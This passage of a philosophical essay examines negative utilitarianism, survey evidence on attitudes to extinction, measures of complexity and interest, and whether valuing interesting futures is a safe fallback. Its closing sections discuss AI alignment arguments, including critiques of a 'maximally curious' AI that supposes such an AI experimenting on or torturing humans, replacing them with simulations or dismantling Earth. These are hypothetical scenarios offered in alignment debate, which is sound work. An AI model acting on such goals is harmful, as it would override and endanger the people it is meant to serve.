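People's judgements about averages are even stranger. In the last experiment, 482 participants compared two worlds. One contained a thousand people, all at the maximum level of happiness or misery. The other contained the same thousand and a thousand more whose lives were less extreme. When the first thousand were miserable, participants tended to prefer the larger world, even if the added people were also miserable, at −90. Chao's averaging also implies that the larger world is better in this case.

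The same participants rejected the principle when they saw it stated in general terms. On average, they said it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if the newcomers were less unhappy than everyone else. In the misery condition, 35 per cent of participants contradicted their own choices in this way. Participants who were told to think carefully also relied less on averages and more on totals, although the shift was clear only for happy populations.

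### Is losing everyone much worse than losing most people?

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between the first and the second. He thought it was between the second and the third, because only extinction removes all the generations that could have followed.

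Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 per cent, to make recovery more plausible. Of the people who saw this basic version in Britain, 83 per cent ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last. These participants then said which difference was greater. Only 23 per cent of them chose the difference between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying, so Parfit was right about most of them.

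Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, participants were told that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, with much greater happiness and far less suffering. The table shows the share of those with the expected ranking who thought extinction was uniquely bad.

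| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample. Among Oxford students, the promise of a very good future raised the share from 37 to 77 per cent. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and forget later generations unless reminded of them.

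The promised future resembles Near-paradise, since suffering is greatly reduced but not necessarily zero. Most participants thought losing it was worse than the deaths of 80 per cent of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only suffering counts. Two features of the design weaken this evidence. This version's description of extinction also mentioned the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture, so happiness may not account for the whole change. And anyone who ranked extinction first, as a strict negative utilitarian might, was not asked the second question.

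### How many people think extinction would be bad?

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity died out within about a century.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, 2022 | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| 143 Chinese, 2023 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
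| 251 Americans, 2024 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

In an earlier survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78 per cent of 183 Americans called extinction bad. Respondents could answer only "bad" or "not bad", and the lack of a middle option may explain part of the difference between the surveys.

Participants most strongly supported three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. Most imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered extinction bad even without suffering. So pain does not fully explain their opposition, though it may explain why some people call extinction bad.

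The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on the question they are asked. In the 2022 sample, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When the 2024 sample ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before it became the top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. Among those who had first considered a risk to a city of one million, it was 9.5 per cent. But the two groups gave extinction about the same priority over other issues, so a question can change the numbers people state without changing what they would do.

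### What can opinions tell us about a theory?

These experiments provide evidence against the claim that most people are neutral about creating happy people, and evidence for Parfit's prediction about extinction. Rejecting neutrality therefore doesn't defy common sense, at least when the added person would be extremely happy.

In his *Life 3.0* survey, published by the Future of Life Institute, the physicist Max Tegmark asked what a future civilisation should strive for. His *Superintelligence survey* (2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people. They chose to take part in a survey that accompanied his book on artificial intelligence, so they may want different things from the future than other people do, and a large sample does not correct for this. The question also presupposes that there will be a civilisation, so someone could want it to minimise suffering above all and still think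 that having no civilisation would be worse.

A survey could not settle which theory is true, even with a perfect sample. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a conflict between utilitarianism and our intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions, and the same question arises for negative utilitarianism. If popularity were enough to make a moral judgment true, adding a thousand people at −90 to a thousand at −100 would be both an improvement and bad, because the same participants endorsed both judgments.

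Explaining where an intuition comes from may give us less reason to trust it. Caviola and colleagues suggest that evolution made us more concerned to avoid harm than to gain pleasure, because missing a danger is more likely to be fatal than missing a pleasure. A total utilitarian could use this to dismiss the extra weight people give to suffering. But evolution also gave us a strong attachment to survival, so a negative utilitarian could dismiss our horror of extinction on similar grounds. Both arguments need a further reason to think the intuition is mistaken, since evolution could also have given us true beliefs about what is bad.

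### Could status quo bias explain the results?

Negative utilitarians can reply that people dislike extinction because they are used to a world with people in it, a bias that Ajantaival's reversal test is meant to correct.

The studies of extinction cannot rule this out, because they all start from a populated world. The version in which people become sterile comes closest, since nobody is killed, but those people still lose the ability to have children, which they may want.

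The experiment that began with an empty world is more useful. Participants still thought that adding a happy person made things better, and they gave a slightly positive rating of 4.25 to adding someone whose life was exactly neutral. A bias towards the status quo, in which no one existed, would have pushed both ratings towards 4. Participants may still have brought an attachment to human life from their own world, but that is a different bias from resistance to change.

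This evidence counts against the strict view's claim that Empty and a world of pure happiness are equally good. It bears less on Near-paradise, because the added person never suffered. The button studies give the negative utilitarian some support, since people demanded much more happiness before they would create a world than before they would call its existence good. They may judge existing worlds too leniently, but they may equally hesitate to be responsible for someone's suffering, which is closer to the omission bias that Ajantaival also mentions.

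A more direct test would be to describe Near-paradise to two groups. The first would judge whether it would be better for that world to end painlessly before the headache, and the second whether it would be better for it never to begin. If most people in both groups preferred Near-paradise to exist, status quo bias could not be the main explanation. If only the first group did, the cause could be either that bias or concern for the plans of people who already exist.

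## What would it mean to value complex or interesting futures?

People who call human extinction bad because it would end all human progress seem to value something about an inhabited future besides its happiness. Perhaps they value it for being more complex or interesting than a world of bare rock. If Empty scores lowest of all worlds on some value, nobody can use that value to recommend Empty.

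Happiness can break the tie between Empty and Untroubled, but some negative utilitarians do not think happiness is worth creating. They might still think minds, art or knowledge are worth creating. Smart considered a similar idea in his footnote about how remarkable conscious experience is.

Whether Empty really gets the lowest score depends on what we measure. On the best-known mathematical definition of complexity, it can get the highest.

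### The length of a description

Mathematicians usually define complexity for strings of digits, since a long enough string can describe anything a computer can represent, such as a novel, a genome or the arrangement of atoms in a room. Suppose three strings are each a million binary digits (bits) long.

| String | First 20 digits | Shortest program that prints it | Time that program takes |
|---|---|---|---|
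| All zeros | 00000000000000000000 | Very short | Short |
| Coin flips, with 1 for heads | 01101000111010110010 | About as long as the string | Short |
| Pi in binary | 11001001000011111101 | Short | Longer, because it has to calculate |

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. "Print 0 a million times" is enough for the zeros. The digits of pi look as patternless as the coin flips, but a short program can calculate them. The coin flips follow no rule, so their program almost certainly has to contain the whole list. A coin could land tails a million times, but fewer than one string in a thousand of a given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Changing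 the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, since a program in one language can begin with instructions for simulating another.

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for noise. The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, treats it as a measure of randomness and points out that organised things usually contain less information than random strings of the same length, because they are constrained by having to work or mean something. The computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, observes that a hot gas, like the DNA of a California condor, takes many bits to describe. If Empty contains only hot gas, it scores higher on this measure than an inhabited planet made of the same particles.

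### The work behind an object

Bennett prefers a measure he calls logical depth, which is the time the shortest program for a string takes to run. The zeros are shallow because their program only repeats one digit, and the coin flips are shallow because theirs only copies out a list. Only pi could be deep. Bennett says its second million digits may be, because nobody knows a program for them that is both short and fast, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. An ordinary computer can calculate a million digits within seconds, so pi is at best slightly deep compared with anything that took evolution billions of years.

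A slightly longer program might run much faster than the shortest one, so Bennett gives a more exact definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be at least s bits shorter. For example, a program that just lists the digits of pi runs quickly but is almost a million bits longer than it needs to be. Similarly, any theory on which a deep object arose quickly has to assume a lot that a slower history would explain.

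Bennett proves a "slow growth law" for depth, which says that a quick process is very unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep. In his example, adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient makes the contents much more complex, because the bacterium carries evidence of a long evolution. When it multiplies and fills the flask, the copies add very little. Age alone doesn't make an object deep. An old rock with an uneventful history is shallow because a computer could simulate that history quickly, while a fossil in the rock is deep.

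Depth is close to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's idea of the best possible world. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he wrote that God chose the world that is simplest in its laws and richest in phenomena. He noted that some curve passes through any set of dots scattered on a page, but that we call the dots irregular when the rule for the curve is very complicated. Neither a world of noise, which has no simple law, nor a world of zeros, which has no richness, would meet his standard. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with output that looks random but comes from a simple rule. The living things in this substitute world would have very low Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as ours, which is roughly the combination Leibniz wanted. However, Leibniz thought God's main aim was the happiness of minds, so richness was only part of his standard.

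At a conference, somebody asked Bennett whether our universe was deeper than any other conceivable one. He didn't know, but guessed that other universes might waste less motion and lose less of what they had already computed.

There is no general method for calculating either measure. A string that looks like noise may be the output of a short program that nobody has found, perhaps because it takes an extremely long time to run. We can prove that a string isn't random by producing a short program for it, but in general we cannot prove that a string is random. Anyone ranking real futures by depth would have to rely on estimates.

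### Depth as a measure of good

Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, asks whether mathematics could supply a standard of good not centred on humans. He suggests that things are valuable when they are complex, or hard to replace, and that a good deed increases the complexity of the universe. This explains why it is especially bad to destroy the last copy of a good book or the last member of a species. It also gives value to complex thoughts and emotions, which he treats as patterns of atoms in the brain.

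Bennett himself raised two problems with his proposal. The first is that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He answered that we should look at average consequences, and the bomb at Hiroshima destroyed private thoughts and relationships that nobody could reconstruct from the rubble or from survivors' memories. The second is that extra copies of a book add hardly any depth, while we would like to think many people's happiness matters much more than one person's. He replied that people's experiences overlap so little that they are not copies. A member of the audience asked whether each tree would then be unique too, which would make beavers wicked for felling them. Bennett guessed that individuality fades out somewhere between humans and bacteria. He ended the talk by saying that an ethics based on mathematics was possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people.

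The answer about Hiroshima doesn't say that the victims suffered and died, which most people would mention first. If emotions matter only as intricate patterns, an intricate misery is worth as much as an equally intricate joy. Depth can also outlast the people who produced it. Bennett once found the pull-tab of a beer can on the ground and argued that it made the ground nearly as deep as the civilisation that had brewed the beer, because nothing else could plausibly have produced the tab. When a colleague asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he said that the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much". By the same reasoning, if Near-paradise ended painlessly and left its buildings standing, it would lose little depth until the ruins decayed.

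Bennett could say that what matters is how much separate deep information a world contains, so that losing the private thoughts of a thousand people would be a loss even if one pull-tab remained. But this total is different from depth, and he does not define it. It also would not settle how Mindless compares with Untroubled, because the machinery in Mindless may hold more deep information than ten quiet lives if it is the product of a long and eventful history.

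### Variety and unity

Another way to avoid rewarding mere quantity is to count the different kinds of thing in a world and ignore copies. In the *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz argued that filling a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil would be poor taste, not wealth.

To count kinds of things, we have to decide what makes two things different in kind. If we count four-digit patterns in the three strings, the zeros contain only one, while pi and the coin flips both contain all sixteen, so variety does not distinguish pi from noise. If every exact arrangement of particles counts as its own kind, a changing cloud of gas has enormous variety. If the kinds are species or styles of music, a rainforest or a city has more variety than the gas. A world can have variety with nobody in it, but the list of kinds reflects what the person counting cares about.

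Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), adds a requirement that would exclude the gas. He proposes that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, which increases with the diversity of its parts and with how tightly something unifies them. The digits of pi have both properties, since they vary but a single rule connects them, whereas the zeros lack diversity and the coin flips lack unity. Works of art and living organisms are more typical examples of organic unity. Nozick's idea fits many judgements about value, but it doesn't specify how to measure unity or weigh it against diversity, so two people could accept it and still rank most worlds differently.

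In *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a principle of maximum diversity, according to which the laws of nature and the initial conditions make the universe as interesting as possible. He meant this as a guess about how the universe is, and it does not follow that we should make it more interesting. He also thought that an interesting universe had to be hard to live in, with ice ages, plagues and death to keep life from settling into a rut. That is a serious drawback for a negative utilitarian, and it affects whether it is safe to pursue an interesting future.

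### Complex worlds and interesting experiences

All the measures so far describe things that could exist unobserved. G. E. Moore defended the idea that such things can have value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined one world of extraordinary beauty and another that was just a heap of filth, and supposed that no one had ever seen or could ever see either. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. Later in the book, he conceded that unseen beauty was worth almost nothing compared with experiencing it, and by 1912 he doubted that anything could be good in itself without some consciousness. Even if his original judgement was right, it only helps us choose between worlds without sentient beings. It could be a reason to prefer a beautiful Mindless to a barren Empty, but it isn't a reason to want anyone to exist.

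The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a measure that does require an observer. On his account, data are interesting to an observer while the observer is getting better at predicting them, and therefore at compressing them:

interest = bits needed to store the data before learning − bits needed after learning.

The zeros soon stop being interesting because the observer has nothing left to learn about them, and the coin flips are never interesting because they have no pattern to learn. Suppose someone who has stored a million binary digits of pi one by one realises what they are and replaces the list with a 5,000-bit program. The discovery saves 995,000 bits, but after that the string is as dull as the zeros. If compression progress is the measure, the most interesting thing is therefore whatever an observer is currently learning fastest, and an observer who already understood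 everything would find nothing interesting.

This observer doesn't need to feel anything. A program can get better at predicting digits without having any experiences, so Mindless could score highly if its machines learn. To rule this out, we have to value interesting experiences themselves. In *The Interesting and the Pleasant* (2023), the philosopher Lorraine Besser describes two people who read the same biography of the novelist Jack Kerouac. Ingrid is enthralled, while Anna has to force herself to finish and cannot forgive Kerouac for leaving his daughter. Besser argues that interestingness is therefore a feature of the experience, not of the book. It arises from what the reader brings to the activity and feels like mental arousal. The title of Erraticus' *An Experience Is ‘Interesting’ but the World Is Not* (2018) expresses the same view.

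Besser argues that interesting experiences, like pleasant ones, are good in themselves for the person who has them. An experience can be interesting without being pleasant. She accepts that even a fascination with pictures of dead bodies has some value for the person who feels it, though other values may outweigh it. She leaves open how much interest counts compared with other goods, and her account concerns what is good for a person, so it doesn't cover how to add up interest across a population. In *Engagement, Experience, and Value* (2023), a reply to her critics, Besser also considers people with severe cognitive impairments, whose cases pose an obvious difficulty for a value that depends on mental engagement.

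A complex world can be boring to everyone in it, and people can find simple things absorbing. Besser, for example, often enjoys looking at trees. The difference between being complex and being interesting matters when comparing the three worlds that strict negative utilitarianism ranks equal. In the table, Empty contains nothing complex unless noted.

| What we value | What it ranks highest | Does it need an observer? | Empty, Mindless or Untroubled? |
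|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Noise | No | Whichever is most disordered, which is Empty if it is full of hot gas |
| Logical depth | Things that take long computation to produce from a short description | No | Mindless or Untroubled, depending on their histories |
| Variety | The largest number of different kinds | No, but someone must choose the kinds | Mindless or Untroubled, depending on the kinds |
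| Compression progress | Whatever the observer is learning fastest | Yes, though it may be a machine without feelings | Untroubled, unless the machines in Mindless learn faster |
| Interesting experience | Experiences that absorb the people who have them | Yes, a sentient one | Untroubled, if anyone there finds anything interesting |

Only valuing interesting experience guarantees that Empty and Mindless tie for last, because interesting experience, like happiness, is a good that someone has to feel. A negative utilitarian who adopts it as a tie-breaker gives up the minimalist claim that there are no independent goods. Someone who doubts that happiness is worth creating will also need a reason to think that fascination is worth creating.

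### The LessWrong proposal

In the LessWrong post *Complexity based moral values*, Dmytry suggested that people already judge right and wrong by a vague sense of complexity. He compared the pleasure of art, which passes through complex circuits in the brain, with pleasure from a wire and a battery. He found the wire revolting because it was so simple.

Dmytry's most useful argument concerns copies. Utilitarians add up welfare, but when several things have a lot in common, their combined complexity is less than the sum of their separate complexities. If someone made ten duplicates of a person and synchronised their brains every 20 seconds, he did not think the duplicates should get ten times as much candy, or that anyone should cut up another person to provide them with transplants. A measure of complexity gives this result without a special rule, because the duplicates share nearly all their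 information.

He also thought the measure could explain why torturing one person might be worse than putting a speck of dust in the eyes of any number of people, since the specks are all alike and a long torture is a complicated event. Many people want that conclusion, but the reason is strange, because unrelieved agony can be as monotonous as the string of zeros without being any less terrible.

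One commenter objected that pursuing complexity literally would mean pursuing entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Dmytry agreed that the way to maximise a person's complexity would then be to heat them to the highest attainable temperature or throw them into a black hole. He had meant an intuitive kind of complexity that is low for both regular patterns and noise, and he admitted that the mathematics for it might not exist yet. Logical depth partly meets the objection because it is low for both. But the intuition depends heavily on background knowledge. In Dmytry's own example, well-encrypted copies of Shakespeare look like random digits, and we call them complex only once somebody tells us what they are.

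Another objection, which also applies to depth, is that people want others to be happy for particular reasons that happen to be complex, such as enjoying a painting, and not for just any complex reason. The commenter who made this point imagined someone happy because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars on the way to work was prime. Dmytry replied that this calculation was far simpler than recognising a painting. Others answered that he had missed the point, which applied to any arbitrary rule, however complicated. One asked whether he would take a pill that made his happiness depend on a more complex but unrelated function, as someone who valued complexity itself should want to do.

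Another commenter compared complexity in morality with consistency in belief. True beliefs are consistent with each other, but making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true. Similarly, good lives may always be complex, but adding complexity to a life doesn't make it better. So, as somebody else in the discussion put it, there is a world of difference between "our values are complex" and "we value complexity".

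This distinction undermines the proposal as an account of what people value, but complexity can still be evidence of whether a world contains what they value. If the things we care about nearly always produce complex worlds, low complexity suggests that something valuable is missing. High complexity is much weaker evidence that something valuable is present, because a world can be complex in many ways without containing anything that anyone wants.

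### Does a good experience lose value when repeated?

Several of these measures give little or no credit for repetition. The blogger Wei Dai examined a related puzzle in his 2009 post "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity", quoted in *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity*. Most people would pay much less than 100 times as much to see a film 100 times as to see it once, and the same is true of saving 100 strangers rather than one. We call this boredom in the case of the film and think it sensible, but with the strangers we call it scope insensitivity and often regard it as a mistake.

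We may value watching a film only for the enjoyment, whereas some people value a stranger's life apart from how good it feels to save it. Wei Dai accepts that this may explain why we treat saving lives differently from rewatching a film, but he asks for an argument. Any reason for counting every life equally must not also show that the hundredth viewing is worth as much as the first. Feeling good about saving strangers isn't enough of a reason, because we feel good about films too.

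Readers of the post questioned the comparison. One suggested that the proper parallel was saving the same person 100 times, because the film is the same each time but the strangers are not. Another argued that lives might have diminishing value without our noticing. Suppose the value of a population is the square root of its size. With about eight billion people already alive, saving 100 is worth almost exactly 100 times as much as saving one, because the curve is nearly straight over so small a range. This reply does not carry over to a comparison with Empty, where we start from no one and a thousand people would be worth only about 32 times as much as one.

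Boredom is no reason to discount repeated experiences further, because it already lowers the happiness of the person who is bored. A film may bore someone on the hundredth viewing, but if a hundred people each see it once, no one is bored by the repetition. To test whether repetition matters apart from boredom, we can imagine a viewer who forgets the film every night and enjoys it just as much each time. If only experience counts, the last viewing is as good as the first, so someone who thinks it is worth less values variety for its own sake.

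People also regret some kinds of boredom. Wei Dai mentions a music lover who wishes a favourite piece still moved him as it once did. If people could edit their minds, they might remove this boredom, but someone who removed the wrong kinds could end up doing a single thing over and over. He expects that after careful thought we would choose to reduce some of our boredom and keep the rest.

If a rule ignores copies, so that a thousand identical happy lives are worth no more than one, the same principle suggests that a thousand identical tortures are no worse than one. Few people would accept this, and negative utilitarians have the least reason to. They could apply the discount only to good things, as Arrhenius and Bykvist do when they limit the value of happiness but count bad lives in full. Each identical sufferer would then count, while additional identical happy people would add little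 or nothing. This avoids the problem, but the difference has to be justified by a view about suffering, because valuing complexity and variety gives no reason to treat the two kinds of copy differently.

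## Would a preference for interesting futures be a safe fallback?

A negative utilitarian could use a preference for interesting futures in three ways. It could break ties, such as the one between Empty and Untroubled. It could decide between worlds that the main theory doesn't compare. Or it could replace the main theory whenever that theory gives an intolerable ranking, as many people find the ranking of Empty above Near-paradise. The more a fallback value decides, the more harm its faults can do. A replacement is therefore riskier than a tie-breaker, because it may choose any world rather than only those the main theory ranks equally.

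A safe fallback value should pass four tests:

- It ranks at least one inhabited world above Empty.
- It does not favour worlds with great suffering.
- It requires sentient beings, so a world of unfeeling machines cannot win.
- It has no worthless extremes, meaning worlds that score very highly but contain nothing anybody would want, such as endless random noise.

On the strict view, a universe of noise is exactly as good as Empty, so only great suffering would be a disaster. But someone content with Empty would not need a fallback.

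### Interest scores for the six worlds

Complexity and interest are hard to measure, so the scores below are made up. They are based on the assumptions that the machinery in Mindless is extremely intricate, that hardship makes a world more eventful, and that the ten people in Untroubled lead quiet lives.

| World | Interest | Suffering | Sentient beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless | 90 | 0 | None |
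| Mixed | 80 | 400 | 100 |
| Near-paradise | 70 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Miserable | 60 | 900 | 100 |
| Untroubled | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | None |

Different ways of using the scores put different worlds first:

| Rule | World in first place |
|---|---|
| Most interest | Mindless |
| Least suffering, then most interest | Mindless |
| Least suffering, then most interest, among inhabited worlds | Untroubled |
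| Most interest, among inhabited worlds | Mixed |

Minimizing suffering first and then maximizing interest still selects Mindless, because it is the most interesting of the three worlds with no suffering. If the world must also contain sentient beings, this rule selects Untroubled. Maximizing interest first among inhabited worlds selects Mixed, where some people suffer unbearably. None of the four rules selects Near-paradise, though a rule that allowed one unit of suffering and then maximized interest among inhabited worlds would.

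Requiring sentient beings also leaves a loophole. Suppose we add one contented caretaker to Mindless. The world now has a sentient being, no suffering and an interest score of 90, so it beats Untroubled, even though the caretaker may never look at most of the machinery. We could close the loophole by counting only the interest that somebody feels, as in Besser's account of interesting experiences. The caretaker's world would then score only for whatever absorbs the caretaker.

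Even with the loophole closed, a preference for interesting futures would rarely affect the choice, because it only breaks ties and two real futures hardly ever have exactly the same expected suffering.

### Filling gaps in an incomplete ranking

Some theories leave many pairs of worlds uncompared, and Eckersley wanted AI systems that make high-stakes decisions to leave some comparisons open on purpose. Using interest to fill such gaps can produce a circle. Take the critical-range theory with a range from 0 to 3. It ranks Untroubled above Mindless but cannot compare Mixed with either. With interest filling the gaps:

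- Untroubled is better than Mindless, according to the critical-range theory.
- Mindless is better than Mixed, because 90 is more than 80.
- Mixed is better than Untroubled, because 80 is more than 20.

We could avoid the circle by discarding every option that the main theory ranks below another available option, then choosing the most interesting of the rest. If all three worlds are available, this rule discards Mindless and selects Mixed. But if Untroubled becomes unavailable, the rule no longer discards Mindless, and selects it because it is more interesting than Mixed. So removing an option that the rule would not have selected anyway changes which one it selects.

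Counting only felt interest solves this problem, since Mindless then scores 0. But if the other scores stay the same, Mixed still scores higher than Untroubled, and ten people end up with lives at −34.

### Replacing the main theory

Using interest as a fallback requires a rule for when the main theory's verdict is bad enough to replace. Suppose we rank worlds by interest instead whenever the main theory ranks Empty above a world full of happy people. Strict negative utilitarianism ranks Empty above Near-paradise, so we would switch to interest, which favours Mindless or, among inhabited worlds, Mixed. Nobody who made the rule wanted either result. They objected to the original verdict because they thought a thousand happy lives were worth a headache. A preference for interesting worlds does not include that judgement, so they would do better to add it to the main theory.

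Another option is to subtract suffering from interest at a fixed rate. If each unit of suffering cancels one unit of interest, Near-paradise scores 69, Untroubled 20, Empty 0, Mixed −320 and Miserable −840. Near-paradise ranks first among the inhabited worlds as long as each unit of suffering cancels between about 0.026 and just under 50 units of interest. This is a good result over a wide range, but the method makes interest part of the main theory. It also needs a common scale for interest and suffering, which is at least as hard to justify as one for happiness and suffering.

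### "Value is Fragile"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, gives a reason to think that no single value can safely stand in for all the others. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. He imagines minds that share nearly all our values but lack one:

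- A mind without boredom replays a single excellent experience until the end of time.
- A mind that values feelings, but not what they are about, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.
- A mind that places no value on experience makes genuine discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether the last of these is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

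A preference for interesting futures guards against the endless replay, but not reliably against the deceived mind or the unfeeling mind. If only felt interest counts, the deceived mind scores very well, since everything seems new to it. If real discoveries count even if nobody feels anything, the unfeeling mind scores well. We could require interesting experiences of things that really are as they seem, but then we would be relying on three values (interest, experience and truth) instead of one.

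In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. Felt interest covers boredom and consciousness but leaves out sympathy, the quality that would make someone object to Miserable.

He also doubts that every kind of novelty is worth having. His essay *Complex Novelty* (2008) discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has set his own mind to find woodwork fascinating and has carved more than 160,000 table legs. Each leg absorbs him completely, so he would score well on a measure of felt interest. Yudkowsky wants lives that keep offering new problems that teach something general.

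*Value is Fragile* answers an objection from people who consider themselves cosmopolitan. They can imagine a galaxy full of strange beings who find great value in their own goals, and they think it bigoted to insist on human ones. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy, but he thinks it will come about only if somebody's goals aim at it, because the wish for a strange and wonderful universe is itself a human value. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would not have that wish, and would fill the universe with paperclips.

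Sceptics reply that boredom is useful for nearly any goal, because an agent that keeps repeating itself will miss better methods. Even a paperclip maker would have to master space travel and the dismantling of planets, and its history might fill many fascinating books. Yudkowsky answers that most such agents would explore only as long as it helped them achieve their goals. If an agent had to perform a task a million times and found a method in the first 1,000 trials that was too good to justify further search, it would use that method for the other 999,000. The sceptics can add that rivals might force it to keep learning, which seems right if there are rivals. But none of this experimentation requires anybody who feels interest, so the reply would show that the future would be complex, not that it would contain interesting experience.

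The essay relies on Yudkowsky's earlier posts for most of its argument, and readers who have not accepted those will find the main claim more asserted than proved. Its examples still count against any fallback that consists of one value. They need not worry a strict negative utilitarian, because a universe of paperclips contains no suffering, but they should worry someone who adopted a preference for interesting futures in order to have a reason to want an inhabited one.

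### Bostrom's uninhabited society

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how something like Mindless could come about. He considers an economy of competing digital minds, in which it might be more efficient to break minds up into specialised parts that trade services with each other than to keep them whole. If consciousness is no use in such an arrangement, competition could remove it. The resulting society would be more intricate and technologically advanced than ours, but no one in it would be conscious to benefit.

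This society would score very highly on most measures of complexity. One might reply that such sophisticated information processing is bound to be conscious, so a mindless society of this kind is impossible. If so, pursuing complexity would also produce sentient beings, which answers the objection that it ignores sentience. But those beings could be miserable, and a preference for complexity would still ignore their suffering.

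### Are conflict and misery more interesting?

Miserable has three times the interest score of Untroubled, on the assumption that suffering makes a future more interesting. The same assumption is familiar from fiction, where writers put their characters through grief, danger and defeat because readers would soon stop reading a novel in which everything went well.

Yudkowsky points out in *Serious Stories* (2009) that we would not want to live the lives in most of the stories we admire. The tragedy interests the reader, who is safe at home, but a person living through it may be unable to think of anything except the pain. If we count only the interest that inhabitants feel in their own lives, Miserable's score might fall well below 60.

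Spectators and victims can share a world, though. Many Romans were surely absorbed as they watched gladiators fight to the death. If a world's score is the total of everybody's interest, a large enough audience can make up for the suffering in the arena. Arrhenius and Bykvist found the same fault in total utilitarianism, which adds up happiness instead of interest.

A better answer for defenders of interest is that difficulty does not have to hurt much. Chess, mathematics and detective stories hold people's attention without causing great suffering. Untroubled's score of 20 is an assumption, and if its ten people were brilliant and curious enough to raise it to 85, it would rank first among inhabited worlds even when interest has priority. Yudkowsky himself considers removing the most crushing pain while leaving milder kinds. But a rule that puts interest first will still select a world containing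 torture if that world is the most interesting one available, so the rule's safety depends on which worlds happen to be interesting.

### The argument that a curious AI would keep us

The best-known attempt to rely on such a value in practice comes from Elon Musk. When he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said he would have paused the development of superintelligent AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by Scott Alexander, quotes his alternative, which was to make the AI "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. Musk objected to programming morality into an AI because someone would have to choose whose morality, and he feared that an AI with a moral goal could easily flip to the opposite goal. He argued that a curious, truth-seeking AI would want to keep humanity because a world with humans is more interesting than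 one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

Alexander likes curiosity and shares Musk's unease about building one culture's morality into an AI, but he doesn't think the plan would keep people safe. He notes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely ends well for the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or make half of humanity happy and use the other half as a control group. The post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* adds that such an AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture.

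The AI's curiosity about us would also fade as it learned more. Suppose that in each decade it learns half of what it did not yet know about us. After a century, only (1/2)¹⁰ of the original amount, or less than a thousandth, would be left to learn. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, the AI might find sentient lizard-people more interesting. Even while it was still studying us, it might not keep the original humans, since scanning everyone and running simulations could take fewer resources, and crude simulations might take fewer still.

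Musk's comparison with Mars leaves out this competition for resources. Humanity may be far more interesting than bare rock, but the AI could put the same matter to many other uses. Alexander imagines it taking the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

Musk's defenders could answer that humans keep inventing new things, so the AI would never run out of things to learn. They could add that interference would spoil the observations. Zoologists protect wild populations partly because they learn less from caged animals. This is a reasonable argument that humans would survive, but it gives little reason to think they would be protected from suffering, since a zoologist who doesn't want to disturb animals may also let them starve.

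Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to instil the intended kind of curiosity. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. He gives several examples:

- An AI that wants to know every fact about the solar system might destroy everything in it, because an empty solar system leaves nothing unknown.
- One that is curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, who would make the world more complicated.
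- One that follows a definition of complexity from information theory might replace humans with random noise.

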